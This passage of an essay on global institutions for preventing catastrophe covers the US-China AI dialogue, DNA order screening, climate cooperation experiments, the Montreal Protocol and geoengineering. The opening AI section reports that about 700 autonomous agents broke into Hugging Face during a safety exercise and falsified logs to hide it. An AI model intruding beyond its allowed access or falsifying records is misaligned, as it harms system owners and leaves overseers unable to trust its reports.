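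China and the United States held their first AI dialogue the same month, during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then visited Donald Trump in Washington, where they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the purpose of the dialogue as exchanging views on risks and benefits. Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what anyone may build. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel and what each government would have to tell the other.

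Recent events show why the American and Chinese governments want a hotline. VOA, the American broadcaster, reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. If agents like these entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the United States had attacked it. A call from Washington saying it was an accident would help only if Beijing believed it, and a government that had attacked would say the same thing. American officials would therefore have to hand over evidence, such as the agents' records, which might reveal secrets about the AI company or its models.

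They would also have to know about the incident themselves. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold for notifying each other, and probably technical staff to handle the notifications. Resolution 1540 likewise relies on national law to carry out an international duty. The United States has so far relied on a voluntary accord with leading AI companies. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* lists the accord's deadlines, including one for hiring an outside auditor by the end of 2026, but none for reporting incidents to the government.

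A Chinese commentary, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, suggested a more demanding agenda for November. It proposed that the two sides define what counts as a major risk and agree on which incidents to report, how soon, and what should follow if a country fails to report one. Agreeing on consequences for failing to report would give the channel some authority.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI undertake major military actions on its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the more general Chinese account cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military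 Situations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Trump said in an interview that he and Xi both favoured minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions (*Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*).

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Counting chips would not help, because an outsider cannot tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it. The understanding may still be useful if it discourages both armies from automating their most dangerous decisions, but it is a statement of intent that either side can abandon without anyone noticing.

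The leaders' meeting was separate from the formal dialogue between officials, which UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* says the two governments had set for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still treated the dialogue as a future event, and suggested that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. As of 24 November, that month's meetings had produced an oral understanding about military AI, but no published definition of an incident and no inspection.

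A treaty like MIRI's is much further away. In September, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports, and in Shenzhen he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. His government does control chips, but it does so to compete in the AI race. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened scrutiny of chip exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was building its own industry, which he thought was many years behind. If that industry catches up, a future institution would have to monitor two supply chains and could no longer rely on a few Western and Taiwanese companies to control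 the hardware.

### Screening DNA orders

Synthetic biology has a similar point of control. Laboratories often order custom-made DNA from companies. In 2018, Noyce, Lederman and Evans reported that they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments bought by mail. A company can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is before sending anything. This screening intrudes very little on most people, since few ever order DNA.

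Many of the largest suppliers of synthetic DNA have voluntarily screened orders since 2009 through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Most countries do not legally require screening, so a company that screens pays for checks that its competitors can skip. The screening is also easy to evade. Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024) tested it by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them.

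A global institution would need only modest powers to improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders. It could oblige every state to require screening, send test orders to check whether companies comply, and tell customs officers in other countries which suppliers had failed. Resolution 1540 already requires states to control materials related to biological weapons, so the Security Council could add a screening requirement without creating a new institution. Somebody would have to keep the list of dangerous sequences up to date, and keep part of it secret because an attacker could use it to learn what to look for.

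As with AI chips, technical progress will weaken this control. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI tools to redesign known toxins and found that screening software missed many of the new versions, though updated software caught most of them. Machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench are a more fundamental problem, because their owners do not need to order DNA from anyone. Manufacturers can build screening into the machines, so there would still be few companies to regulate. If people could one day make such machines from ordinary parts, that control would disappear too, and governments would have to choose between watching individuals and finding defences that work after an attack has begun.

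## Preventing catastrophic overuse of shared resources

The last capacity on Bostrom's list, managing the very worst tragedies of the commons, deals with damage that builds up from many small acts. One person with a DNA synthesizer might be able to start a pandemic, but it takes many drivers, farmers and power stations to ruin the climate.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the phrase "tragedy of the commons" famous in 1968 with the example of a pasture open to everyone. Suppose ten herders share one. An extra cow is worth 1 to its owner, but it eats grass that the other cows need, so each of the ten herders loses 0.2. The owner still gains 0.8, while the group loses 1. So every herder keeps adding cows, and they all end up poorer. The herders face the same prisoners' dilemma as the rivals in an arms race, but with more players.

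### When nature sets a limit

In Hardin's pasture, each extra cow does about as much harm as the one before. Other commons have a threshold. Suppose the grass recovers every year with up to 100 cows on it, but dies for good with 101. Once there are 100 cows, no herder wants to add another, because that would kill the grass the herder's own cows eat. But a herder who expects somebody else to add one anyway has no reason to hold back, so the herders still need to trust each other. Game theorists call this a coordination or assurance problem, and it takes less power to solve than a prisoners' dilemma. An institution that counts the cows and publishes the number may be enough, whereas in Hardin's pasture it would also have to punish people.

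Fish stocks, antibiotics and satellite orbits may all have thresholds, but overuse of most shared resources isn't dangerous enough to concern an institution that exists only to prevent catastrophe. The collapse of the cod fishery off Newfoundland in 1992 put about 30,000 people out of work and was terrible for the region, but it didn't threaten civilization. The climate is the most plausible exception, because it affects everyone and could change abruptly.

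In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues tested how people behave when they face a known threshold. They gave each member of a six-person group 40 euros. In each of ten rounds, players could put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common fund. If the fund reached 120 euros, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost the rest of their money with a probability of 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1, depending on the group.

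If all six players give their fair share of 20, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody gives anything, each keeps an average of 40(1 − p).

| Probability of loss | Each player expects if nobody gives | Each player keeps if all give a fair share | Groups that reached 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.1 | 36 | 20 | 0 of 10 |

The groups in the bottom row acted reasonably, since paying 20 euros to avoid a 10 per cent risk of losing 40 is a bad bargain. The top row is more worrying because half the groups failed even though cooperation was worth five times as much as doing nothing. The players could not talk to each other, and giving was risky. Someone who gave 20 euros in a group that fell short could expect to keep only 2, compared with 4 if they had given nothing.

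Talking first helps groups a great deal in avoiding a shared loss. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), groups of ten proposed a target and made non-binding pledges before they contributed. Each player had 31 euros and could give up to ten chips costing 10 cents each and up to ten costing 1 euro each. Every chip given paid each of the ten players 5 cents, representing the benefit of slowing gradual climate change. If the group gave fewer than 150 chips, each player lost 15 euros. A fair share was 15 chips, which cost 6 euros. Eight of ten groups avoided the loss, and in each of the two that failed, one player gave far less than they had pledged. When the size of the loss was uncertain but players still knew the threshold, all ten groups succeeded.

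### What uncertainty does to cooperation

Cooperation collapsed when the players knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg ran 20 groups under this condition. On average, the groups proposed giving 166 chips, pledged about 158 and gave 77. Sixteen groups gave so little that they were certain to suffer the loss, and the other four still had at least an 80 per cent chance of it.

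This happens because uncertainty about the threshold turns the game back into a prisoners' dilemma. Once a group has given 100 chips, each additional chip lowers the risk of losing 15 euros by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the player who gives it, plus the usual 5 cents. But the chip costs a euro, so a selfish player stops giving, even though the chip is worth 2 euros to the group.

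The same calculation predicts how uncertain the threshold can be before cooperation fails. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, each chip in that range cuts the risk by ten percentage points and is worth 1.55 euros to the giver, which is more than it costs. If the threshold lies between 140 and 160, each chip is worth only 80 cents, which is less than it costs. Giving stops being worthwhile once the range is wider than 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction with 500 students in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping*. Eight of ten groups avoided the loss when they knew the threshold exactly. When the range was 145 to 155, four of ten gave enough to be certain of avoiding it. No group did so when the range was 140 to 160 or wider.

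Real climate thresholds are much less certain than this. One well-known estimate puts the danger point for the polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and the atmosphere has been inside that range for decades. Titton (2026) points out in *The Uncertainty Premium of Climate Tipping Points* that even the probability of many tipping points is hard to estimate.

Better science might narrow the range in which a threshold could lie. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had six-person groups play a ten-round game in which they gave money to avoid a disaster. Groups that knew the threshold avoided disaster 90 per cent of the time. Groups that knew only that it lay between 0 and 240 dollars had a 42 per cent chance on average. Groups that received a warning halfway through,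 which narrowed the range to between 108 and 132 dollars, had a 61 per cent chance, though in so small an experiment the difference could easily be luck. Only two of the ten groups that got the warning gave enough to be completely safe, which would have taken a fair share of 22 dollars from each member. A real warning might also come too late, since scientists can locate a tipping point most precisely when it is close.

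### From students to states

These experiments are good at showing cause and effect because the researchers could change one thing at a time, but they don't measure how likely 193 governments are to cooperate. A student who breaks a pledge loses a little goodwill, while a government may face opposition from voters and coal companies for keeping one. Governments also have options that the students lacked, such as paying each other or imposing tariffs.

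States are also much less equal than the players in Milinski's game were. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the game with starting sums between 20 and 60 euros and found that players with less money gave a larger share of it. Poor countries are unlikely to accept that pattern knowingly.

Inequality in emissions may help. China produces roughly 30 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases, so its choices can determine whether the world crosses a threshold. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* argues that a large emitter would cut its emissions out of self-interest if it were confident that enough others would too. A country that produces 0.1 per cent almost never has that reason, though other states can pressure it more easily. Talking will not persuade everybody. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook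 reverses inaction against collective risks*, communication encouraged players who were already inclined to cooperate but had no effect on the real free riders.

### The Montreal Protocol

Where fear of crossing a threshold is too weak to deter states, they can create penalties. The best example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Every country has ratified it, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP 2018).

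The Montreal Protocol has a narrow mandate. The consolidated text, *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019), has ten articles of limits (2A to 2J), each covering a particular group of gases. The protocol's authority over those gases is unusually strong. The parties can tighten the limits on a gas already on the list by making an "adjustment". They have to try for consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide. The University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the rule that adjustments bind all parties and normally take effect six months after notice.

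The original majority also had to include states that used at least half of the controlled chemicals. An amendment published by UNEP instead requires separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest, so neither group can outvote the other. According to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the parties met in Copenhagen in November 1992 and brought the end of CFC production in rich countries forward from 2000 to 1996. The decision bound every party from September 1993. The parties have so far made their adjustments by consensus, but a government negotiates differently when it knows that the others could outvote it.

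Adding a new gas is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. A majority can therefore decide how quickly every member state must give up CFCs, but it cannot extend the treaty to coal. This division seems sensible for an institution meant to prevent catastrophe, because it lets the institution keep up with the science without giving it power over new subjects.

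In 2016 the parties met in Kigali and amended the protocol to cover hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These gases do not harm the ozone layer, but many warm the climate more than a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Industry had adopted them largely because the protocol was eliminating CFCs, so the treaty had helped create the problem. Under *The Kigali Amendment* (Ozone Secretariat, 2016), the limits for developed countries fall to 15 per cent of the starting level from 2036. Scientists have estimated that the phase-down could prevent up to half a degree of warming by 2100.

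### Making it costly to stay out

The protocol also restricts trade with states that refuse to join. Under the original version, reproduced in UNEP's *Article 4*, members had a year to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later had to ban imports of products containing them. A non-member that meets the same limits and reports its data can be exempted. In the current text on UNEP's website, a state counts as a non-member only for the chemicals whose limits it has not accepted, so the penalty is almost as narrow as the mandate. The drafters also considered a ban on goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, but the parties later concluded that this was impractical.

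A simple example shows how such a ban changes a state's incentive to join the treaty. Suppose a state trades the controlled goods with 100 others, and trade with each is worth 0.1 to it. Apart from its effect on trade, joining leaves the state worse off by 3, even after counting the extra protection. Under the ban, members and outsiders can't trade these goods with each other. If nobody else has joined, staying out is worth 10 and joining is worth −3. If everybody else has joined, staying out is worth 0 and joining is worth 7. Joining becomes the better choice once more than 65 of the others have joined.

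States therefore want to join if they expect most others to, and the problem is getting the first ones to join. The Montreal Protocol addressed this by taking effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the substances it controlled, so no state had to begin alone.

Trade penalties would have been useless against a state that could not afford to replace its factories. In 1990, the parties therefore set up a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. Developing countries hold seven of the 14 seats on its executive committee. China and India joined the protocol only after the parties agreed to create the fund. It has since paid out more than 4 billion dollars.

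The protocol does not need many inspectors, because scientists can measure the gases in the air. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although every country claimed to have stopped making it. Measurements in South Korea and Japan pointed to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. The cheating went on for years without ruining the ozone layer, which supports Bostrom's view that not every polluter has to be caught in advance.

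Still, the ozone problem was unusually easy to solve. A few companies made most CFCs, substitutes were available at a moderate price, and the US government calculated that the country would benefit from a phase-out even if it acted alone. The protocol is good evidence that these powers work together, but weaker evidence that they could get the most powerful countries to do something very expensive.

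### Climate treaties and a climate club

Members of the 1992 climate convention have never agreed on a general voting rule, so they decide by consensus. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries only. A state that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30 per cent in the next period, but it could avoid this by leaving the protocol. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each state chooses its own target, and the compliance committee cannot punish any state. The United States left the agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

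Rich countries have promised money, most recently at least $300 billion a year by 2035. Unlike payments from the Multilateral Fund, this money does not cover defined costs in return for binding limits.

These differences probably exist mainly because giving up fossil fuels is a much bigger sacrifice than giving up CFCs. Fossil fuels still provide about four-fifths of the world's energy, and governments that let a majority set the date for ending CFCs are far less willing to let a majority decide how they generate electricity. A trade ban like the Montreal Protocol's would also be hard to limit to a few products, because making almost anything takes some fossil energy.

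The economist William Nordhaus proposed a way round this in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members would agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide, such as 25 dollars a tonne, and put a small uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model, only very small coalitions lasted without a penalty, but a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in most of the world at that price. He preferred a uniform tariff to a charge on the carbon in each product because most emissions come from things countries do not export, such as heating and electricity.

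Suppose a state exports goods worth 300 billion dollars a year to club members and would lose a net 10 billion by joining. If its exporters bore the whole cost of a 5 per cent tariff, it would lose 15 billion by staying out, so it would join. If the same tariff covered only steel and cement, and these were a tenth of its exports, it would lose 1.5 billion by staying out, so it would not join. The European Union's carbon border charge, which has applied in full since January 2026, is closer to the second case. It covers a few heavy industries and is meant mainly to protect European producers from competitors who pay less for carbon.

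A climate club would penalise non-members with a tariff, a penalty that climate agreements lack, and a few large economies could start one without the rest. States could still choose to pay the tariff instead of joining, and the club would work less well when cutting emissions is expensive. In Nordhaus's model, even a 10 per cent tariff could not hold a broad club together at a carbon price of 100 dollars. Uniform tariffs would also break existing trade rules, and a large outsider could retaliate. If neither the United States nor China joined, the club would be unlikely to force them to.

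### Whether many small authorities can do it

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom thought people had drawn the wrong lesson from Hardin, because many real pastures, unlike his, have rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had managed shared land and water for centuries without either a powerful government or private owners. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. In many of her cases, the users made the rules and monitored each other, and a first offence brought only a small penalty.

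Ostrom applied this to the atmosphere in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009). "Polycentric" means that many authorities overlap and no single one is in charge. She argued that cities, regions, companies and states can all cut emissions now, and that many have local reasons to, such as cleaner air or lower fuel bills. They can try different policies and copy those that work. A single global policy takes too long to negotiate, may be wrong, and will fail if the people it binds do not trust it.

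The best evidence for her approach is the falling price of clean technology. German subsidies, Chinese factories and many other national programmes cut the cost of solar panels by about 90 per cent in the 2010s, without any global authority ordering it. Cheap technology can remove much of the need for enforcement. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, cooperation fails when players know only that the threshold lies between 100 and 200, because expensive chips cost 1 euro and are worth only 20 cents to the giver. If they cost 20 cents or less, cooperation could hold despite that uncertainty.

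Ostrom's case is weaker where one large user can cause the disaster. A small penalty for a first offence makes sense in Törbel because one extra cow will not ruin the pasture. Suppose instead that the world must cut its emissions by 75 per cent to stay below a threshold, and a state that produces 30 per cent of them refuses to cut anything. Even if every other state stopped emitting, emissions would fall by only 70 per cent. Ostrom did not claim that local action would be enough on its own. Overlapping authorities can still reduce what a central institution has to do, but somebody must be able to influence the largest emitters.

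### When one state can do too much

Solar geoengineering creates the opposite problem. It would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, most likely with sulphur particles that aircraft release high in the atmosphere. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, its particles cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or so. Smith and Wagner estimated in 2018 that a programme would cost a little over 2 billion dollars a year in its first 15 years, which dozens of governments could afford.

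Too few states cut emissions because it is expensive, but geoengineering is so cheap that one state might do it for everybody, which the economist Martin Weitzman called the free-driver problem. If three states want 0, 1 and 2 degrees of cooling, and each can add particles to the atmosphere but none can remove them, the world gets 2 degrees. Weitzman suggested that states vote on the amount of cooling and require more than a simple majority to increase it.

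Honest mistakes make the problem worse. Bostrom notes that if several actors can each take a step alone, the chance that at least one does approaches certainty as their number grows. For example, if geoengineering would be a mistake, and each of 20 capable states had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one did.

There are few rules to stop solar geoengineering. In 2022, an American start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons containing a little sulphur dioxide in Mexico, and the Mexican government responded by announcing a ban. States discussed a resolution on solar geoengineering at the UN Environment Assembly in 2024 but could not agree on one.

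An institution would need the right to forbid geoengineering or set its level, but it would not need intrusive inspections. Satellites could detect the particles released, and a programme large enough to matter would need years of continuous flights. The particles also fall out of the air within a year or two, so most of the cooling would end soon after the flights stopped. Other states would have far more time to respond than in a nuclear breakout. But if the state responsible were a great power, the others might not be able to make it stop.

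Stopping a programme that has run for decades would be dangerous, because the warming that its particles had masked would return within a decade or two, much faster than farmers and ecosystems could adapt. A ban would then no longer be enough, and the institution would need the power to keep the programme going, through wars and financial crises if necessary.

### What "worse global warming" would require

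Bostrom assumes that geoengineering does not work in this scenario. If it did work, an institution with a fleet of aircraft and a modest budget might prevent disaster without telling any state how to produce energy. But if the institution were masking 15 degrees of warming, a long interruption would be disastrous. Without geoengineering, the institution has to control emissions.

He also suggests ways the problem could be harder than real climate change. Fossil fuels might be more abundant and clean energy more expensive. Greenhouse gases might build up for a long time with little visible effect before temperatures shot up. People would then have no clear threshold to fear. Cooperation collapsed under that condition in the laboratory, so voluntary pledges would almost certainly fail.

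The institution would therefore need the power to set limits on emissions and tighten them by majority vote, as Montreal's parties can do for CFCs. The limits would have to bind states that voted against them, and states could not be free to leave on a year's notice. Bostrom says such an institution "could compel every state to do its part", but it would not have to compel every state at first. The G20 countries produce more than three-quarters of emissions, and the hundred countries that emit least produce about 3 per cent. Smaller states would have to accept the limits eventually, especially if polluting industries moved to them.

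It would also have to measure emissions. This is much less threatening than looking for weapons, because counting coal shipments and power stations reveals few military secrets, and satellites can do part of the work. Cheating on a scale that mattered would be difficult to hide.

The penalties would have to be much heavier than Nordhaus's. If joining cost the state in the earlier example 60 billion dollars a year instead of 10 billion, the tariff would have to be above 20 per cent. Trade penalties also have a limit, because a state cannot lose more than its trade is worth. Poor states would need money as well as the threat of penalties, since many could not otherwise afford to replace their power stations. An institution without a fund would have to use more coercion, and would still fail wherever a government was willing to comply but could not pay.

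Supporting research would make all this easier, but it would be necessary only if clean energy would otherwise be so expensive that no realistic penalty could make states adopt it. The institution would not need to monitor individuals or manage fisheries and forests in general, though it would have to count the carbon that forests release. Its mandate could cover only a short list of gases, but limiting them would affect most of the economy, including power stations, farms, steelworks and nearly everything people buy.

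It is less clear whether the institution would need armed force. Warming of 15 or 20 degrees would devastate the large emitters too, and they know that their own emissions matter, so they have more reason to cooperate than a great power that expects to win a war. But a government might not believe the science, or might expect the others to give in first. If it controlled 30 per cent of emissions and would rather face an embargo than give up coal, trade penalties would fail, and the others would have to consider using force against a great power. They would have decades to try every other measure first if they started while the warming was still hard to see.

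## Which powers can be left out

A world government modeled on national ones would do much more than keep the peace, control weapons and limit pollution. It would also set tariffs, manage a currency, decide who may live where, redistribute income, protect rights and put down small wars. Supporters of each of these powers connect it to humanity's survival, and some of the connections are real.

There is still good reason to be strict about which powers count as necessary. In a 2018 blog post replying to Bostrom, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson worried that extreme cases make bad policy, much as lawyers say they make bad law. It is very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more government against unlikely disasters that more government might cause. With enough steps, one can construct a story in which the lack of almost any power leads to the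 end of civilization. Even when such a story is convincing, a broad power isn't necessary if a narrower one would be enough.

### Economies, borders and rights

The institution does not need general powers over trade and money. The case for them rests mainly on the 1930s, when the Depression helped to bring Hitler to power and closed markets gave some states a reason to seize raw materials. But an institution that could suppress arms races and guarantee borders would still have stopped Germany after Hitler came to power. Open markets could not have replaced that guarantee, since Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers in 1913, a year before they went to war. An economic collapse could pass Bostrom's lower threshold by itself, but it would have to be more than three times as deep as the Depression. The institution does have to control trade in a few things, such as centrifuges,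 but it can do that as part of controlling dangerous technology.

The institution may need an emergency power to suspend travel temporarily during an outbreak, but not a say in who settles where, which can be left to each state. Blake and Gilman note in *Children of a Modest Star* (2024) that the 1918 influenza took three months to get from Kansas to Europe, while the virus that causes COVID-19 spread from Wuhan to Europe and North America within three weeks. An engineered virus might force every country to close its airports within days, and one country that kept them open could undermine the closure. Immanuel Kant made a similar distinction between travel and settlement in 1795. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought strangers had a right to visit a foreign country but not to settle there without the inhabitants' agreement.

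A fairer world might produce fewer terrorists, as some supporters of redistribution expect, but Bostrom argues that having fewer would-be mass murderers would reduce the risk only slightly. A better argument for redistribution is that poor states cannot afford the laboratories, police and power stations that the institution would require of them. That justifies paying for those things, which is a much smaller task than making incomes more equal.

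The best argument for a mandate over human rights is that a government that can silence anyone can also hide an outbreak or a weapons plant. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new disease. But a general mandate over elections, religion or fair trials would reach far beyond this problem. A narrower rule could forbid states from punishing people who report a new disease or a forbidden weapon, and give inspectors the right to speak to witnesses alone. This might still achieve little in a police state, which can always find another charge. The institution's charter might also list rights that its own inspectors must respect, but that would limit its powers rather than add one.

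The institution can do without the power to control countries' forms of government. Kant argued for such control because he thought a state with a representative government was less likely to go to war without good reason. In other states, the ruler can start a war without asking the citizens. Jean-Jacques Rousseau went further and thought that well-governed states would have no cause for war and no need of a world government. Modern democracies have rarely fought one another, but an institution that tried to impose a new constitution on Russia or China would risk causing the kind of war it exists to prevent. Democracies can also race to build dangerous technologies, and they burn a lot of coal.

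Small wars can grow into large ones. In July 1914 Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia, and about a week later most of Europe's great powers were fighting. The alliances that drew them in made the war a catastrophe, so the institution has to be able to keep great powers out of a local war, even if it can't end that war. But a war between medium-sized nuclear powers such as India and Pakistan could pass the lower threshold by itself.

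A strictly narrow institution might have had the troops to intervene in the wars in Congo but no right to send them. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, estimated that these wars killed 5.4 million people between 1998 and 2007, mostly through disease and hunger, though other researchers think the number was much lower. Even the higher estimate is less than a hundredth of the deaths in Bostrom's threshold, and no great power came close to fighting another. The United Nations could still authorise a rescue, but many people would find it hard to respect an institution that did nothing.

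### Using trade as a penalty

An institution can use trade penalties without any say over trade policy. For example, it could ask its members to stop buying from a state that breaks a weapons ban, but otherwise leave them to set their own tariffs. Economists call this "issue linkage".

Suppose a state would gain 5 by breaking the ban and lose 3 when other states broke it too, so it breaks the ban. The same state would gain 4 by breaking a trade agreement and lose 10 when its partners retaliated, so it keeps that agreement. Now suppose that breaking either agreement means losing both. The state would gain 9 and lose 13 by breaking both, and gain 5 and still lose 13 by breaking only the ban, so it keeps both.

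The weapons ban now holds because the trade agreement has 6 to spare. If the state lost only 5 when the trade agreement ended, there would be just 1 to spare. The state would then gain 9 and lose 8 by breaking both agreements, so it would break both. The trade agreement, which had held on its own, would collapse too. Its partners might prevent this by accepting a looser trade agreement that is less tempting to break.

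Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, used a model of tariffs and pollution taxes to examine when linkage creates new enforcement and when it only moves enforcement from one subject to another. If the two policies are unrelated, linkage only moves enforcement. If they interact, as a tariff on cars and a tax on oil do, cheating on both may bring less than the sum of the separate gains. In the example, if the state gained only 7 instead of 9 by cheating on both and still lost 8, both agreements would hold without any loosening. In Limão's model, linkage creates new enforcement only if the pollution crosses borders, governments care a good deal about it, and industries that compete with imports do not have too much influence.

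*Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* reports that linking issues strengthens enforcement when they are substitutes (roughly, when a government that gains on one cares less about gaining on the other). When they are complements, linkage weakens enforcement, and it may be better to hand the issues to separate independent agencies.

A ban on nuclear weapons has little to do with tariffs on shoes, so linking them mostly uses up the spare enforcement power of trade agreements. This is a practical reason to keep the institution's mandate narrow. In the example, the spare 6 would comfortably support two bans like the first, but with four, the state would gain 24 by breaking all its commitments and lose only 22. An institution that also used trade penalties to enforce labour standards, copyright and press freedom might have too little enforcement power left for weapons.

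Linkage can also blur the boundary between the linked subjects. The World Trade Organization (WTO) lets members use import barriers to enforce intellectual property rights, but it also lets them suspend intellectual property obligations over trade disputes. Limão describes how Ecuador won the right to ignore some of its obligations towards the European Union because of a dispute about bananas. He also counts three times as many trade disputes involving non-trade subjects in 1994–99 as in the previous four years, mostly because of intellectual property. Linkage also gives private companies a reason to allege violations. If import barriers were used to enforce a weapons ban, a steelmaker that wanted protection from foreign competitors could benefit from accusing the competitors' government of violating the ban.

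As safeguards, the treaty could list the penalties in advance and require them to end when the violation ends. Members could keep any money from punitive tariffs, so that the institution would not profit from finding violations. The treaty would also need priority over trade law, or a state under penalty could complain that its partners were breaking their trade agreements. This would take a clause like the exception in world trade rules for measures that carry out a state's duties under the UN Charter to maintain peace.

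### The smallest unit that can cope

To decide what an institution should do, Blake and Gilman start instead from subsidiarity, the principle that each task belongs to the smallest unit able to manage it effectively. Local authorities would adapt policies to local conditions, and states would look after development and redistribution. Only problems that no smaller institution can handle, such as climate change and pandemics, would go to planetary institutions. Each planetary institution would deal with a single problem, and experts on that problem, rather than delegates from states, would have a central part in decisions.

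Under subsidiarity, as under the test of necessity, a global institution does not need the power to redistribute wealth, but subsidiarity would give it more tasks overall. No single state can clear debris from orbit or plastic from the oceans, so both seem to be tasks for a planetary institution, though neither problem is likely to destroy civilization. Blake and Gilman want institutions that help many species flourish, and their longer list makes sense for that aim. An institution that exists only to prevent catastrophe should take on a problem only if smaller units cannot manage it and failure would be catastrophic.

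Separate institutions would also make it harder for one body to extend its power from regulating viruses to regulating coal. But a climate body and a weapons body might each need to put pressure on the same great power, and they would rely on the same trade measures and perhaps the same troops. Somebody would have to decide which body had priority. They could also work against each other, for example if the climate body encouraged nuclear power and the weapons body wanted fewer reactors.

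In *Roundtable XXVI-24* (Sluga, Dalby and colleagues, 2025), Simon Dalby welcomes the book's attention to scale but warns that plans of this kind keep running into states' claims to sovereignty. He thinks the World Health Organization's deference to governments hampered its work on COVID-19. According to Glenda Sluga's introduction, another reviewer, Sabine Selchow, thinks the unanswered questions outweigh the proposed solution. Blake and Gilman accept that many practical questions remain. Subsidiarity is a sensible way to assign tasks, but it offers no way to make a great power accept the result.

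### Who pays

The institution's costs depend largely on whether it has an army. The International Atomic Energy Agency's regular budget is roughly 400 million euros a year. An inspectorate that spent ten times as much would cost less than 0.01 per cent of world output. A military force with a tenth of what states now spend on theirs would cost about 240 billion dollars a year, more than sixty times the UN's regular budget.

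Neither requires a general power to tax people. The institution needs money that a member cannot cut off during a quarrel. The UN already has the right to tell its members what they owe, and the United States and China together owe about 42 per cent of its regular budget. But when the UN sent troops to the Congo in the 1960s, the Soviet Union and France refused to pay their shares, even after the International Court of Justice advised in 1962 that these were proper expenses of the organization. By 1964 the Soviet Union owed enough to lose its vote in the General Assembly. The members avoided enforcing that rule by going through almost a whole session without voting.

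The European Coal and Steel Community, which six states agreed to create in 1951, offers a better model. Its executive could charge companies a levy on the coal and steel they produced, but needed the support of two-thirds of the governments to raise it above 1 per cent. A global institution could charge a similar levy on reactor fuel or carbon emissions. A carbon levy would bring in less as emissions fell, so the institution might not want them to reach zero. An endowment would avoid this problem. At a return of 3 per cent above inflation, about 133 billion euros would pay for the larger inspectorate indefinitely, as long as no government froze the money in its banks. It would be hard to fund an army from either source, which is one more reason to prefer arrangements that don't need one.

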